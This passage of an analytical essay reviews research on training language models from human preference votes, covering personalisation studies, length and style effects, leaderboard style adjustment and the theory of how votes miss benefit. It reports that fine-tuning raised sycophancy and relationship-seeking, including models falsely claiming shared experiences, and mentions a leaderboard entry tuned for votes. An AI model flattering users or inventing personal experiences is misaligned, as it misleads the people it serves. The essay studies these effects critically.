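If people had no real preference between the two models, a gap at least this large would occur 4.5% of the time. This p-value of 0.045 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. But comparing several pairs of models makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. After correction for this, the p-value rose to 0.054, just above the threshold.

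The values on either side of the threshold matter less than the size of the study. Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a head-to-head rate that differs from 50% by $\delta$, the number of independent choices needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

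The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 comes from the target of 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the two options are about equally likely to be chosen. With $\delta$ at 0.0282, the formula gives about 2,500 votes.

PRISM-X had far fewer than that. Of the 1,984 trials in the percentages above, about 1,200 went to one of the two tuned models, and only those can be used to compare the two. If the true win rate is exactly 52.8%, a study of this size would detect the difference only about half the time. Collecting 2,500 relevant picks in the same four-way format would have taken roughly 4,100 trials, or over a thousand people instead of the 530 who took part.

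The 95% interval for the personalised model's head-to-head rate runs from just over 50% to about 55.5%. Its advantage could be too small to notice or nearly as big as the pooled model's lead over plain Llama. The experiment therefore doesn't show that personalisation fails, but a large advantage would have been hard to miss.

The comparison between the pooled model and plain Llama needed far fewer votes. Detecting an edge of 6.4 points takes about 480 independent choices, and participants chose one of those two models in around 1,000 trials, so PRISM-X was big enough for its main result.

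### Ratings, bids and behaviour

A single click on a favourite opening answer is a limited measure of preference, so Kirk and colleagues also used several others. After the conversations, participants ranked the models, scored them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The researchers also recorded which model each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they typed to each.

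| Measure | Personalised vs base | Pooled vs base | Prompted vs base | Personalised vs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked from opening answers (odds ratio) | 1.46 | 1.31 | 0.80 | Not significant after correction |
| Ranked first after conversation (odds ratio) | 1.70 | 1.60 | 0.80 | Not significant |
| Preference rating (points out of 100) | +5.8 | +4.3 | −3.6 | +1.5, significant |
| Weekly subscription bid | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | −$0.22 | Not significant after correction |
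| Written to first (odds ratio) | 1.14 | 1.06, not significant | 1.11, not significant | Not significant |
| Characters typed to the model | +13 | +6, not significant | +1, not significant | Not significant after correction |

In the first four rows, both tuned models beat plain Llama and the prompted model lost to it, however people expressed their preference. The tuned models' lead also looks larger in the rankings than in the opening choices, so a few minutes of conversation evidently didn't reduce it.

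The pooled model's 4.3-point lead over plain Llama was modest. Plain Llama scored about 58 in open-ended conversations, and a single score typically varied by some 22 points for reasons unrelated to the model or the person scoring. If that variation is roughly bell-shaped, the pooled model would outscore plain Llama about 56% of the time, much the same as its rate in the opening choices. Its premium in the bids was also modest, at 33 cents a week, or around a tenth of the average bid of $2.96. The instructions described a real sale, but no money changed hands, and participants learned at the end that they couldn't have the subscriptions.

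The ratings are the only measure of preference on which the personalised model significantly beat the pooled one, and that result depends on the treatment of failed answers. A failure in the opening turn cut a model's score by about 56 points, so a model that happened to meet more failures would look worse for reasons unrelated to its training. These are the advantages over plain Llama under three treatments:

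| Treatment of failed answers | Pooled | Personalised | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the failures | +2.3 | +6.3 | 4.0 |
| Adjust for them statistically (main analysis) | +4.3 | +5.8 | 1.5 |
| Drop every trial with a failure | +5.6 | +6.2 | 0.7 |

The gap has a standard error of about 0.7, so chance alone would often produce a lead as large as the personalised model's in the cleanest trials. Kirk and colleagues had a good reason to prefer the adjustment, since it keeps more of the data. But removing the broken trials halves the lead, so it is weak evidence that personalisation adds something.

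Participants' own impressions support the same conclusion. Kirk and colleagues asked them which opening answer felt most personalised. The personalised model beat plain Llama on this question, with an odds ratio of 1.62. The pooled model, which had no information about who was asking, also beat it, with an odds ratio of 1.51, and the difference between the two models wasn't significant. In 79.4% of trials, people chose the same answer as their favourite and as the most personalised, so they may have called an answer personalised because they liked it.

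The prompted model was given a description of the user, but it lost to the version of Llama that had no such information. Participants who were given a prompted model with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion rated it 6 points lower on average and chose its opening answers less often. This is odd, because a model nearly nine times the size ought to make better use of a description. The prompted models wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of their penalty. Kirk and colleagues also warn that they used fairly small open models and didn't optimise the prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how the best current systems would perform with the same information.

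### A topic outside the training data

Three of the four conversation topics in PRISM-X reused PRISM's annotator instructions. The fourth, emotional wellbeing, was new. If training had only improved how the model discussed politics and values, its advantage might disappear when people asked for help with stress.

Kirk and colleagues found no significant drop in preference on any measure and conclude that the advantage generalises. The rankings support this well, since the pooled model's odds ratio for coming first was 1.62 on the familiar topics and works out at 1.56 on the new topic, emotional wellbeing. The opening choices support it less well, with odds ratios of 1.35 on the familiar topics and about 1.19 on the new one. That decline could be chance, because there were only about 530 trials on the new topic and the data are compatible with anything from a one-third cut in the odds ratio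 to a modest rise. The pooled model also felt significantly less personalised in the opening turn on this topic.

Emotional wellbeing may also not be an entirely new subject, because PRISM's annotators could talk about anything they liked in one kind of conversation, and some of them probably talked about their feelings. It is a useful test of whether the preference carries over to nearby subjects, but not of whether it carries over to debugging code or reading a contract.

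### When two measures disagree

Ratings and subscription bids agreed on the best model in 72.3% of conversations, the highest agreement of any pair of measures. Random picks would agree 25% of the time.

Agreement between people's stated preferences and their behaviour was only about 30–39%. The pooled model didn't differ significantly from plain Llama on the three behavioural measures: how often people wrote to it first, how many messages they sent and how much they typed. The personalised model did better than plain Llama on all three, but only slightly. For example, people sent it one extra message for every ten conversations.

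I think the way participants divided their messages is only weak evidence against their stated preference for the tuned models. They had to talk to each model enough to form an opinion, with all four on the screen at once, which would push their messages towards an even split. People may also type more to a model that has misunderstood them. In ordinary use, whether someone comes back the next day would be better evidence of preference, but a 52-minute session can't measure that.

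Even stated preferences weren't perfectly consistent. Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had given in the same trial. The two rankings had the same favourite 68.8% of the time. The average Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders, was 0.57, so the rankings agreed on roughly 79% of pairs.

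Inconsistency of this kind pulls win rates towards 50%, because a careless vote is about as likely to help the worse model as the better one. Correcting for it probably wouldn't reveal a much larger preference for the tuned models. If both rankings contain independent slips, and slips are equally common for every pair, agreement on 79% of pairs implies a slip in about one comparison in eight. Removing the slips would raise the pooled model's win rate from 58% to only about 61%, so people do seem to be divided about which answers they like.

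### Country by country

PLURAL's raters judged which answer was more typical of their country's values, not which one they liked. Agarwal and colleagues had them compare each country's tuned model with the base model, and then with the same base model after DPO on Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset. That dataset had no annotators in Japan, so Japanese raters took part only in the first comparison.

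| The PLURAL model's chance of being chosen over | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72% | 58%, not significant | 71% | 66% |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52%, not significant | No comparison | 57%, not reported as significant |

Raters in India and Japan clearly preferred the PLURAL version to the base model. In Brazil, 40 raters made about 400 judgements, and a margin of error that accounts for repeated use of the same raters and prompts would probably be wide enough to include both 50% and the overall figure of 66%. The Brazilian result therefore can't show whether the training failed there, worked a little or worked as well as elsewhere. For the same reason, a significant result in India and a non-significant one in Brazil don't by themselves show that the two countries differ.

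The automated scores don't easily explain the result in Brazil. When a language model scored the answers against each country's GLOBE profile, the PLURAL models improved on the base model in all five countries tested. The improvement was smallest in Japan, at 15.7%, and largest in India, at 27.7%, yet Japanese and Indian raters favoured their tuned models about equally. Brazil's automated gain was between these two, but its raters favoured the tuned model least. With three countries, this could easily be chance, but it suggests that one shouldn't infer the human results from the automated ones.

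Some of the raters' comments also make me wonder what they were responding to. For a prompt about a family reunion, the baseline model suggested a recurring date and the PLURAL model suggested a WhatsApp group to keep everyone in touch. An Indian rater called the second answer "quintessentially Indian". That is a sensible judgement of which answer sounded more typical of India, but a WhatsApp group is a local habit rather than a value, and a model could win votes with details like this without changing its advice.

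The comparison with Community Alignment is harder to win and more informative because both models had been tuned on preference data from the country in question. A lead over the Community Alignment model would have to come from something particular to PLURAL. The amount of data can't explain the result in India, since the Community Alignment model trained on about 54,000 Indian records and the PLURAL model on about 18,000.

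Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people judged PLURAL's answers more representative of their national values than the baselines' answers. For this stronger baseline, the evidence supports that conclusion only in India. The Brazilian figure of 52% is close to a tie, and the overall figure of 57% may mostly reflect the Indian results.

A question about national values also suits PLURAL's survey-based data better than Community Alignment, whose annotators had picked the answers they personally wanted. A model trained on those choices could lose a vote on national values and still be the one people would rather use. Agarwal and colleagues asked raters which answer matched their own values, but left out the results because they considered the sample too small to represent a country's personal views. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means PLURAL has no published win on personal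 preference.

The gap between PLURAL's 66% and PRISM-X's 56% also doesn't show that survey-based data work better. The PLURAL test used prompts on which the two models' automated scores differed most, which makes a clear verdict more likely, while PRISM-X participants typed whatever they wanted to ask.

### When local training loses

Tuning a model on local material doesn't guarantee that local people will prefer it. *MELLA* (2025) describes an attempt to improve models that handle both images and text in languages with little training data. For Russian, human evaluators tended to prefer the model as it was before fine-tuning. This is only a related case, because the researchers didn't use preference data.

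BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with reference texts, also fell slightly after the Russian training. *MELLA* attributes the fine-tuned model's loss to the evaluators' instructions, which put grammar first. The model may therefore have become more relevant or more accurate and still lost. This explanation is plausible but untested, and testing it would require separate scores for grammar and content.

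*Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) reports the opposite result. Researchers continued training a Llama 3.1 model on Macedonian text and tuned it to follow instructions, but again without preference fine-tuning. People who compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct significantly favoured the Macedonian model, even though the 70B model scored higher on several benchmarks.

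The reasons participants gave help check what "culturally adapted" means in practice. They most often cited better grammar (81.6%), followed by more natural phrasing (60%), and only 37% mentioned cultural appropriateness. Much of the win may have come from writing better Macedonian, which is useful but different from reflecting Macedonian values.

The comparison also used just ten prompts, which limits how well its result generalises to other prompts. If judgements of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect means that ten prompts can never provide more information than 100 independent judgements, however many people vote. Getting more information than that would require more prompts.

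## Which features of an answer win preferences

People may have preferred the tuned models in PRISM-X partly because these models wrote longer answers. Kirk and colleagues report that opening answers averaged 306 characters for plain Llama, 355 for the two tuned models and 262 for the prompted model. The odds that a participant picked an answer as their favourite were 1.57 times as high for each extra 100 characters.

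All of these answers were short. At about six characters a word, plain Llama wrote roughly 51 words and the tuned models 59, so the gap is only about eight words. But eight words could explain a lot of votes. If the odds rise by a factor of 1.57 per 100 characters, then an extra 49 characters should multiply them by

$$1.57^{49/100} \approx 1.25$$

The same sum for the prompted model, which wrote 44 characters fewer than plain Llama, gives 0.82. These predictions come close to two of the three results:

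| Compared with plain Llama | Difference in length | Odds ratio predicted from length | Odds ratio observed | Observed divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised model | +49 characters | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.17 |
| Pooled model | +49 characters | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Prompted model | −44 characters | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

This calculation is rough, because it uses average lengths and assumes that the 1.57 reflects only length. Kirk and colleagues controlled for length more rigorously by rerunning their regressions with length as an extra variable, which amounts to comparing the models as if their answers were equally long. The pattern was similar. The personalised model kept a significant advantage over plain Llama in the opening choices, the rankings and the ratings. The pooled model's advantage shrank more. The prompted model's disadvantage was no longer significant in the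 choices or the rankings.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personalised model keeps an advantage over plain Llama after the adjustment because tailoring answers to individuals helps. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small difference. If the two tuned models wrote answers of similar length, as the single average for both implies, the adjustment should reduce their leads by about the same amount and leave the gap between them borderline, as before. The personalised model may still beat plain Llama mainly because it started with a bigger lead.

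### What length adjustment removes

Whether the adjusted result is the true, unbiased one depends on why people preferred the longer answers.

Suppose someone asks how to lend money to a cousin without a quarrel. One model advises agreeing on the terms first. Another gives the same advice and adds "and put the repayment date in writing". The second answer is about 40 characters longer, and the addition makes it better. If we compare it only with answers of the same length, the model gets no credit for the extra advice.

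Suppose the second model had instead added "and remember that every family is different". The answer is about as long as before, but the extra words are useless. If raters still prefer it, the adjustment correctly removes that part of the model's lead.

In both cases, the regression receives the same information, that the longer answer got more votes. More data of the same kind wouldn't separate the two explanations. Researchers would have to change length alone, for example by padding an answer without adding advice or by cutting words while keeping all the advice, and then have people choose between the versions.

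The raw result includes every vote the model won, even those won by padding. Adjusting for length also removes some of the credit for useful content that needed the space. Other features, such as tone, can distort both results, so they can't be treated as upper and lower limits on the model's real advantage.

Whole conversations are even harder to interpret. The tuned models wrote 297 more characters per conversation than the other two models, and people ranked longer conversations higher. But a person who likes a model may keep talking to it, so the model writes more. Kirk and colleagues therefore put more weight on the opening answers, whose length can't depend on how the conversation went.

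### The traits that fine-tuning strengthened

Kirk and colleagues also looked at what the models were saying. They had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, score the models' side of every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits:

- **Specificity** is concrete content that fits the user's situation, as opposed to platitudes.
- **Sycophancy** is, as before, excessive agreement and flattery.
- **Relationship-seeking** is presenting oneself as a companion, claiming shared experiences and building an emotional connection.
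- **Opinionatedness** is committing to clear positions instead of hedging.

They then ran two kinds of regression. The first estimated how far fine-tuning shifted each trait. The second estimated how many points a participant's 0–100 rating rose with each extra point on a trait, holding the other traits and length constant. Multiplying the two numbers gives a rough idea of how much each trait might have contributed to the tuned models' higher ratings:

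| Trait | Shift with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.24 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.70 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No significant effect | – |

The products add up to about 4.1 points, with 55% from specificity and 45% from sycophancy and relationship-seeking. On average, participants rated the tuned models about 6.9 points above the other two, which leaves about 2.8 points for length and for features that nobody scored.

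These products are illustrative arithmetic, not a mediation analysis, which would estimate how much of the effect of fine-tuning passed through each trait. A mediation analysis would require assuming that nothing else affects both a trait and the rating, and treating length consistently. Kirk and colleagues held length constant when relating traits to ratings but not when measuring the shifts.

The split also depends on the measure of preference. In the rankings, each extra point of specificity multiplied the odds of coming first by 1.33, compared with 1.18 for sycophancy and 1.12 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying the logarithms of these factors by the same shifts puts specificity at 46% of the total and the other two traits at 54%. This suggests that useful tailoring and traits that may harm people both contributed substantially to the gain, but it is too uncertain to say which contributed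 more.

Some of the link between sycophancy and ratings may also arise because satisfied users draw more flattery from the model. In conversations with at least three user messages, Kirk and colleagues found that a more sycophantic user message predicted a more sycophantic reply, with a coefficient of 0.151. The model's sycophancy also predicted sycophancy in the user's next message, but less strongly, with a coefficient of 0.057. Someone who is enjoying a conversation may start praising the model, get praise in return and then give a high rating.

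GPT-5.4 may also have scored the traits incorrectly. Its scores were very consistent between runs, with an intraclass correlation above 0.88 for all four traits, but a grader that misjudged flattery the same way every time would be just as consistent. Sycophancy is especially hard to score because calling agreement "excessive" assumes there is a proper amount. People can disagree about that amount when the subject is controversial or concerns the participant's own values, as it did in half of the trials.

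Having language models do the rating wouldn't remove these preferences. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. The simulated users favoured length, sycophancy and specificity about as much as people did, but they did not favour relationship-seeking.

### What other preference data reward

The tuned models may have picked up these traits from the choices in PRISM. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find which features people favor in such choices without guessing them in advance. They converted each pair of answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model described each feature from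 examples. Finally, they used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

They applied this to seven datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment. LMArena collects votes from visitors to a public website, HH-RLHF is an older dataset from Anthropic, and the Reddit data come from users of that site. Here are some of the features:

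| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11% |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8% |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps instead of a change of mindset | +17% |
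| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits criticism | +12% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8% |

The PRISM results fit the behaviour of the tuned models fairly well. Annotators rewarded substance and marked down definite opinions, and fine-tuning on their choices made the models more specific and slightly less opinionated. Annotators also disliked answers that declined to give an opinion. They may have wanted the model to discuss the subject properly without telling them what to think.

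Movva and colleagues' findings also help explain how training on PRISM could work even though its candidate answers rarely differed in the values that Zhang and colleagues measured. The answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. A model trained on them could learn, for example, to stop avoiding questions about religion, which people everywhere may like. It could then win votes in many countries without having learned much about how those countries' values differ.

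These are correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, so a feature may only accompany what people liked. The features also captured only about two thirds of what a trained reward model could predict about people's choices. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results can't show how much style matters compared with correctness.

Changing a feature directly can give better evidence of whether it causes the preference. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment that varied how assertive the answers were. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also affected their judgement of whether an answer contained errors. This fits the dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF and the preference for definite answers on Reddit. It doesn't contradict the PRISM result, because stating a fact confidently is different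 from taking sides on abortion.

### Do people reward sycophancy or agreement?

The idea that human choices teach models to flatter people dates back to at least 2023, when *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reported an analysis of HH-RLHF. Researchers described each pair of answers in the dataset with 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the annotators' choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, but annotators also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

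An answer can match the user's beliefs because the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate this from inappropriate agreement. Their grader, a language model, first classified each of the user's claims as valid or invalid, then scored how far the answer agreed with it, from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its classification of the agreement as inappropriate or not matched that of most human judges in 92% of 299 examples.

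They used it to compare chosen and rejected answers in three datasets. Chatbot Arena is an earlier name for LMArena. The last column is worked out from the other three:

| Dataset | Chosen answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | How often the more agreeable answer won when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
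| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

When two answers in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena differed in how agreeable they were, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and the two answers were often equally agreeable. But the pooled model in PRISM-X beat plain Llama by a smaller margin, winning about 56% of the time. A preference for agreement could therefore matter a great deal in a test between close models if one model's answers are more agreeable.

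The stronger part of the argument is that people often preferred agreement when it was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one about 14 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Users should be told when they are right, so a preference for such answers is not a concern.

Agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships is more worrying, because a good friend might object to them. In Chatbot Arena, voters favored agreement with these claims by 23.4 points, a larger margin than for valid facts. The margin was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative, at −2.3, in Community Alignment.

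Why was Community Alignment different? Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative annotators and varied candidate answers may help to capture people's dislike of unwarranted agreement. If so, that would be a real point in favour of diverse preference data. However, the datasets also differ in the questions people asked, the instructions they followed and the models that wrote the answers. Nobody has yet varied the annotators while keeping the rest the same. (Smitha Milli is a co-author of both this analysis and the paper that introduced Community Alignment.)

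PRISM wasn't one of the three datasets, so it's uncertain whether its annotators rewarded unwarranted agreement. The rise in sycophancy after training on their choices suggests that they did, but sycophancy can have other causes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a matching description of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points without further training.

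### Leaderboards that adjust for style

Public leaderboards face the same problem as PRISM-X, on a much larger scale. The best known is Arena, the website behind the Chatbot Arena data, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Arena uses these votes to compute a Bradley–Terry ranking. LMSYS (2024), the organisation that published the site's early research, introduced a style-adjusted version of the ranking.

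The method, according to Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, is to add style to the Bradley–Terry formula as if it were another competitor. With length as the only style feature, the formula is

$$\text{log-odds}(A \text{ beats } B) = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \,\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the scores of the two models, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly votes depend on length. Dividing by the total length makes the same gap count for more when the answers are short. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold type and lists.

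After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. Li and colleagues found that length mattered most and formatting had a secondary effect. Formatting looks more important in Movva and colleagues' results, where its effect was +19% with length held constant. The difference may arise because they treated headings, lists and bold type as a single feature and left out questions with objectively correct answers.

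Li and colleagues say their analysis can't separate length from quality. A model that explains its reasoning step by step, for example, may write answers that are both longer and better. They hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly.

The list of adjustments has kept growing. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time isn't a feature of the answer, but a slow response could easily annoy a voter.

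Arena still maintained its style-adjusted ranking in 2026. When andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the published table lacked Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a maintainer updated it by hand. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists two further corrections from that May, both for votes that the site collects by turning ordinary chats into comparisons. One corrects for a tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage that models had when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

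PRISM-X participants favoured the right side of the screen, ranking the rightmost model first 28.6% of the time. This didn't bias the comparison, because Kirk and colleagues had randomised the models' positions. Length and warmth are harder for researchers to deal with because, unlike screen position, they may have a lot to do with the quality of an answer.

An adjustment also covers only the features someone thought to include. In April 2025, Arena announced that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference and should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A developer who trains on votes doesn't need to know which features win them, so even if the leaderboard removes the advantage of length, training can still favour anything else voters like, useful or not.

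This may be one reason to collect evidence other than votes. In June 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. It uses signs such as whether people download the files a model made, express disapproval or have to try again. Users still choose whether to download a file, but that choice is harder to influence with a friendly tone than a vote is.

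### Are length and warmth faults?

Someone could fairly object that treating a preference for longer or warmer answers as bias assumes that a good answer is short and cold. A short answer isn't good if it leaves out what the user needed, and a person writing about a bereavement has good reason to prefer a warm reply. On this view, the raters chose well, and adjusting for style penalises models for giving better answers.

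PRISM-X provides some evidence that people weren't just rewarding length, since specificity was the strongest predictor of ratings even with length held constant. In an answer of around 50 words, an extra sentence also has a decent chance of adding something useful, probably a better chance than in an answer of 500 words.

But specificity, at least as GPT-5.4 measured it, can't fully explain why people preferred longer answers. In a regression of first places that included all four traits, each extra 100 characters still raised the odds by 15% with specificity and the other traits held constant. This doesn't prove that people reward padding, because a score out of 10 can miss useful content and people may write more to models they like.

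A model can be warm without being dishonest, for example by acknowledging that someone is having a hard time. But relationship-seeking, as Kirk and colleagues define it, includes claiming shared experiences, and a language model that says it has also been through a divorce is telling the user something false. Ratings rose with this trait even after allowing for specificity and length, and that is hard to defend as a preference for good answers.

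Agreement is a similar case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results for valid claims support the objection, since a model trained to agree less in general would contradict people who were right, but their results for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena count against it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm could reduce their accuracy and make them more sycophantic. Developers therefore can't assume that a warmer model will give the same advice in a kinder tone, and would have to check the advice separately.

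## Whose preferences an average win represents

Suppose 100 people switch from an old model to a new one. Sixty of them gain one unit of benefit each, and the other 40 lose three units each. If everyone votes for the model that serves them better, the new model wins 60% of comparisons. But the total benefit changes by

$$60 \times 1 - 40 \times 3 = -60$$

so people are on average 0.6 units worse off.

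The vote is misleading because a pairwise choice records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. If the 40 had each lost only a tenth of a unit, the votes would have been the same, but the switch would have raised the average by 0.56 units.

In PRISM-X, the pooled model won about 56% of the votes cast for either it or plain Llama. With that split, replacing plain Llama with the pooled model lowers the average benefit if the people who prefer plain Llama lose more than about 1.3 times as much as the others gain.

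### How preference training adds up disagreement

The same problem affects training. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but that the training algorithm never receives, most obviously who the person is.

In one hypothetical case, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. It asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

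Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other answers. When there are only two answers, this amounts to a majority vote, but a third can change the result. Suppose three in five people prefer answer A to B and B to C, and the other two in five prefer B to C and C to A:

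| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers answer A to each of the others, but a reward model trained on these choices would give B the highest score because B beats C so heavily. This can happen even when A has by far the highest average benefit. If the larger group gets 10 units of benefit from A, 1 from B and 0 from C, and the smaller group gets 0, 2 and 1, then A's average is 6 and B's is 1.4.

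Preference learning ranks answers by average benefit if, roughly, people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant case breaks this condition because people disagree far more about the grant than about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can recover the ranking by average benefit in every case from choices like these, even with unlimited data.

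Researchers demonstrated the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on the mixture has no information about which criterion an annotator used. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on the mixture. Training on harmlessness alone doesn't solve the problem, though, because that model was no better than chance at recognising the more helpful answer to an ordinary question.

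### How much benefit the votes can miss

The opening example assumed that people always vote for the model that serves them better. Real people make mistakes, and they probably make more of them when the difference is small. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their analysis. They assume that each person gets a benefit $u$ between 0 and 1 from every answer, and that the Bradley–Terry model describes each person's choices separately:

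$$P(\text{person picks } a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\,u(a) - u(b)\,]\big)$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how reliably people pick the answer that benefits them more. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but DPO already uses that letter for another quantity.) With $\kappa$ at 5, someone who would gain the full unit from one answer and nothing from the other picks the better one 99% of the time. If the difference in benefit is only 0.1, that person picks it 62% of the time.

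These mistakes make the vote more informative about intensity. Suppose 20 people in 100 get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 80 get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. The average benefit is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B. If nobody made mistakes, A would get only 20% of the votes. With $\kappa$ at 5, the 20 people almost always pick A, and the 80 people, who barely care, also pick it 38% of the time. A's share is then

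$$0.20 \times 0.993 + 0.80 \times 0.378 \approx 50\%$$

A tie is closer to the truth than a heavy defeat for A, but A is 2.5 times as good as B on average. The votes would also be tied if everyone were indifferent, and with one vote per person, no analysis of the votes could distinguish that population from this one.

In the opening example, if one unit of benefit raises the log-odds of a vote by 1, the new model's share drops from 60% to 46%, and it correctly loses. If one unit raises the log-odds by 3, the new model wins again with 57%, so the total can be more misleading when people choose more reliably.

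Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by a method's distortion: the highest average benefit that any model could provide, divided by the average benefit of the model that the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. The bounds describe the worst possible population, with unlimited data. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

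$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible answers. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, can do worse than this. If training may move the model as far as it likes from its starting point, their distortion is at most the square of this bound:

| $\kappa$ | How often people pick the better answer when the difference is 0.1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO |
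|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. The method searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in an average vote, instead of giving each answer a single score.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the worst case for RLHF and DPO much worse, because the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\kappa$. This can happen when the training data mostly compare answers that the starting model rarely gives. A single set of scores can't fit every comparison when people disagree, so the reward model fits the common comparisons and gets the rare ones wrong. If the penalty then keeps the model away from the answers that are common in the data, the model has to choose between answers with unreliable scores.

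These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues constructed the populations that produce them. The bounds show that a large amount of preference data doesn't rule out a loss of benefit, but they don't show that the pooled model in PRISM-X lost any. Similarly, the top model on a leaderboard that uses a Bradley–Terry ranking, such as Arena, could provide much less average benefit than a model ranked below it.

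Knowing which groups a user belongs to can help a model that is allowed to answer different groups differently. For this setting, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that achieves the lowest guaranteed distortion for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is allowed to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

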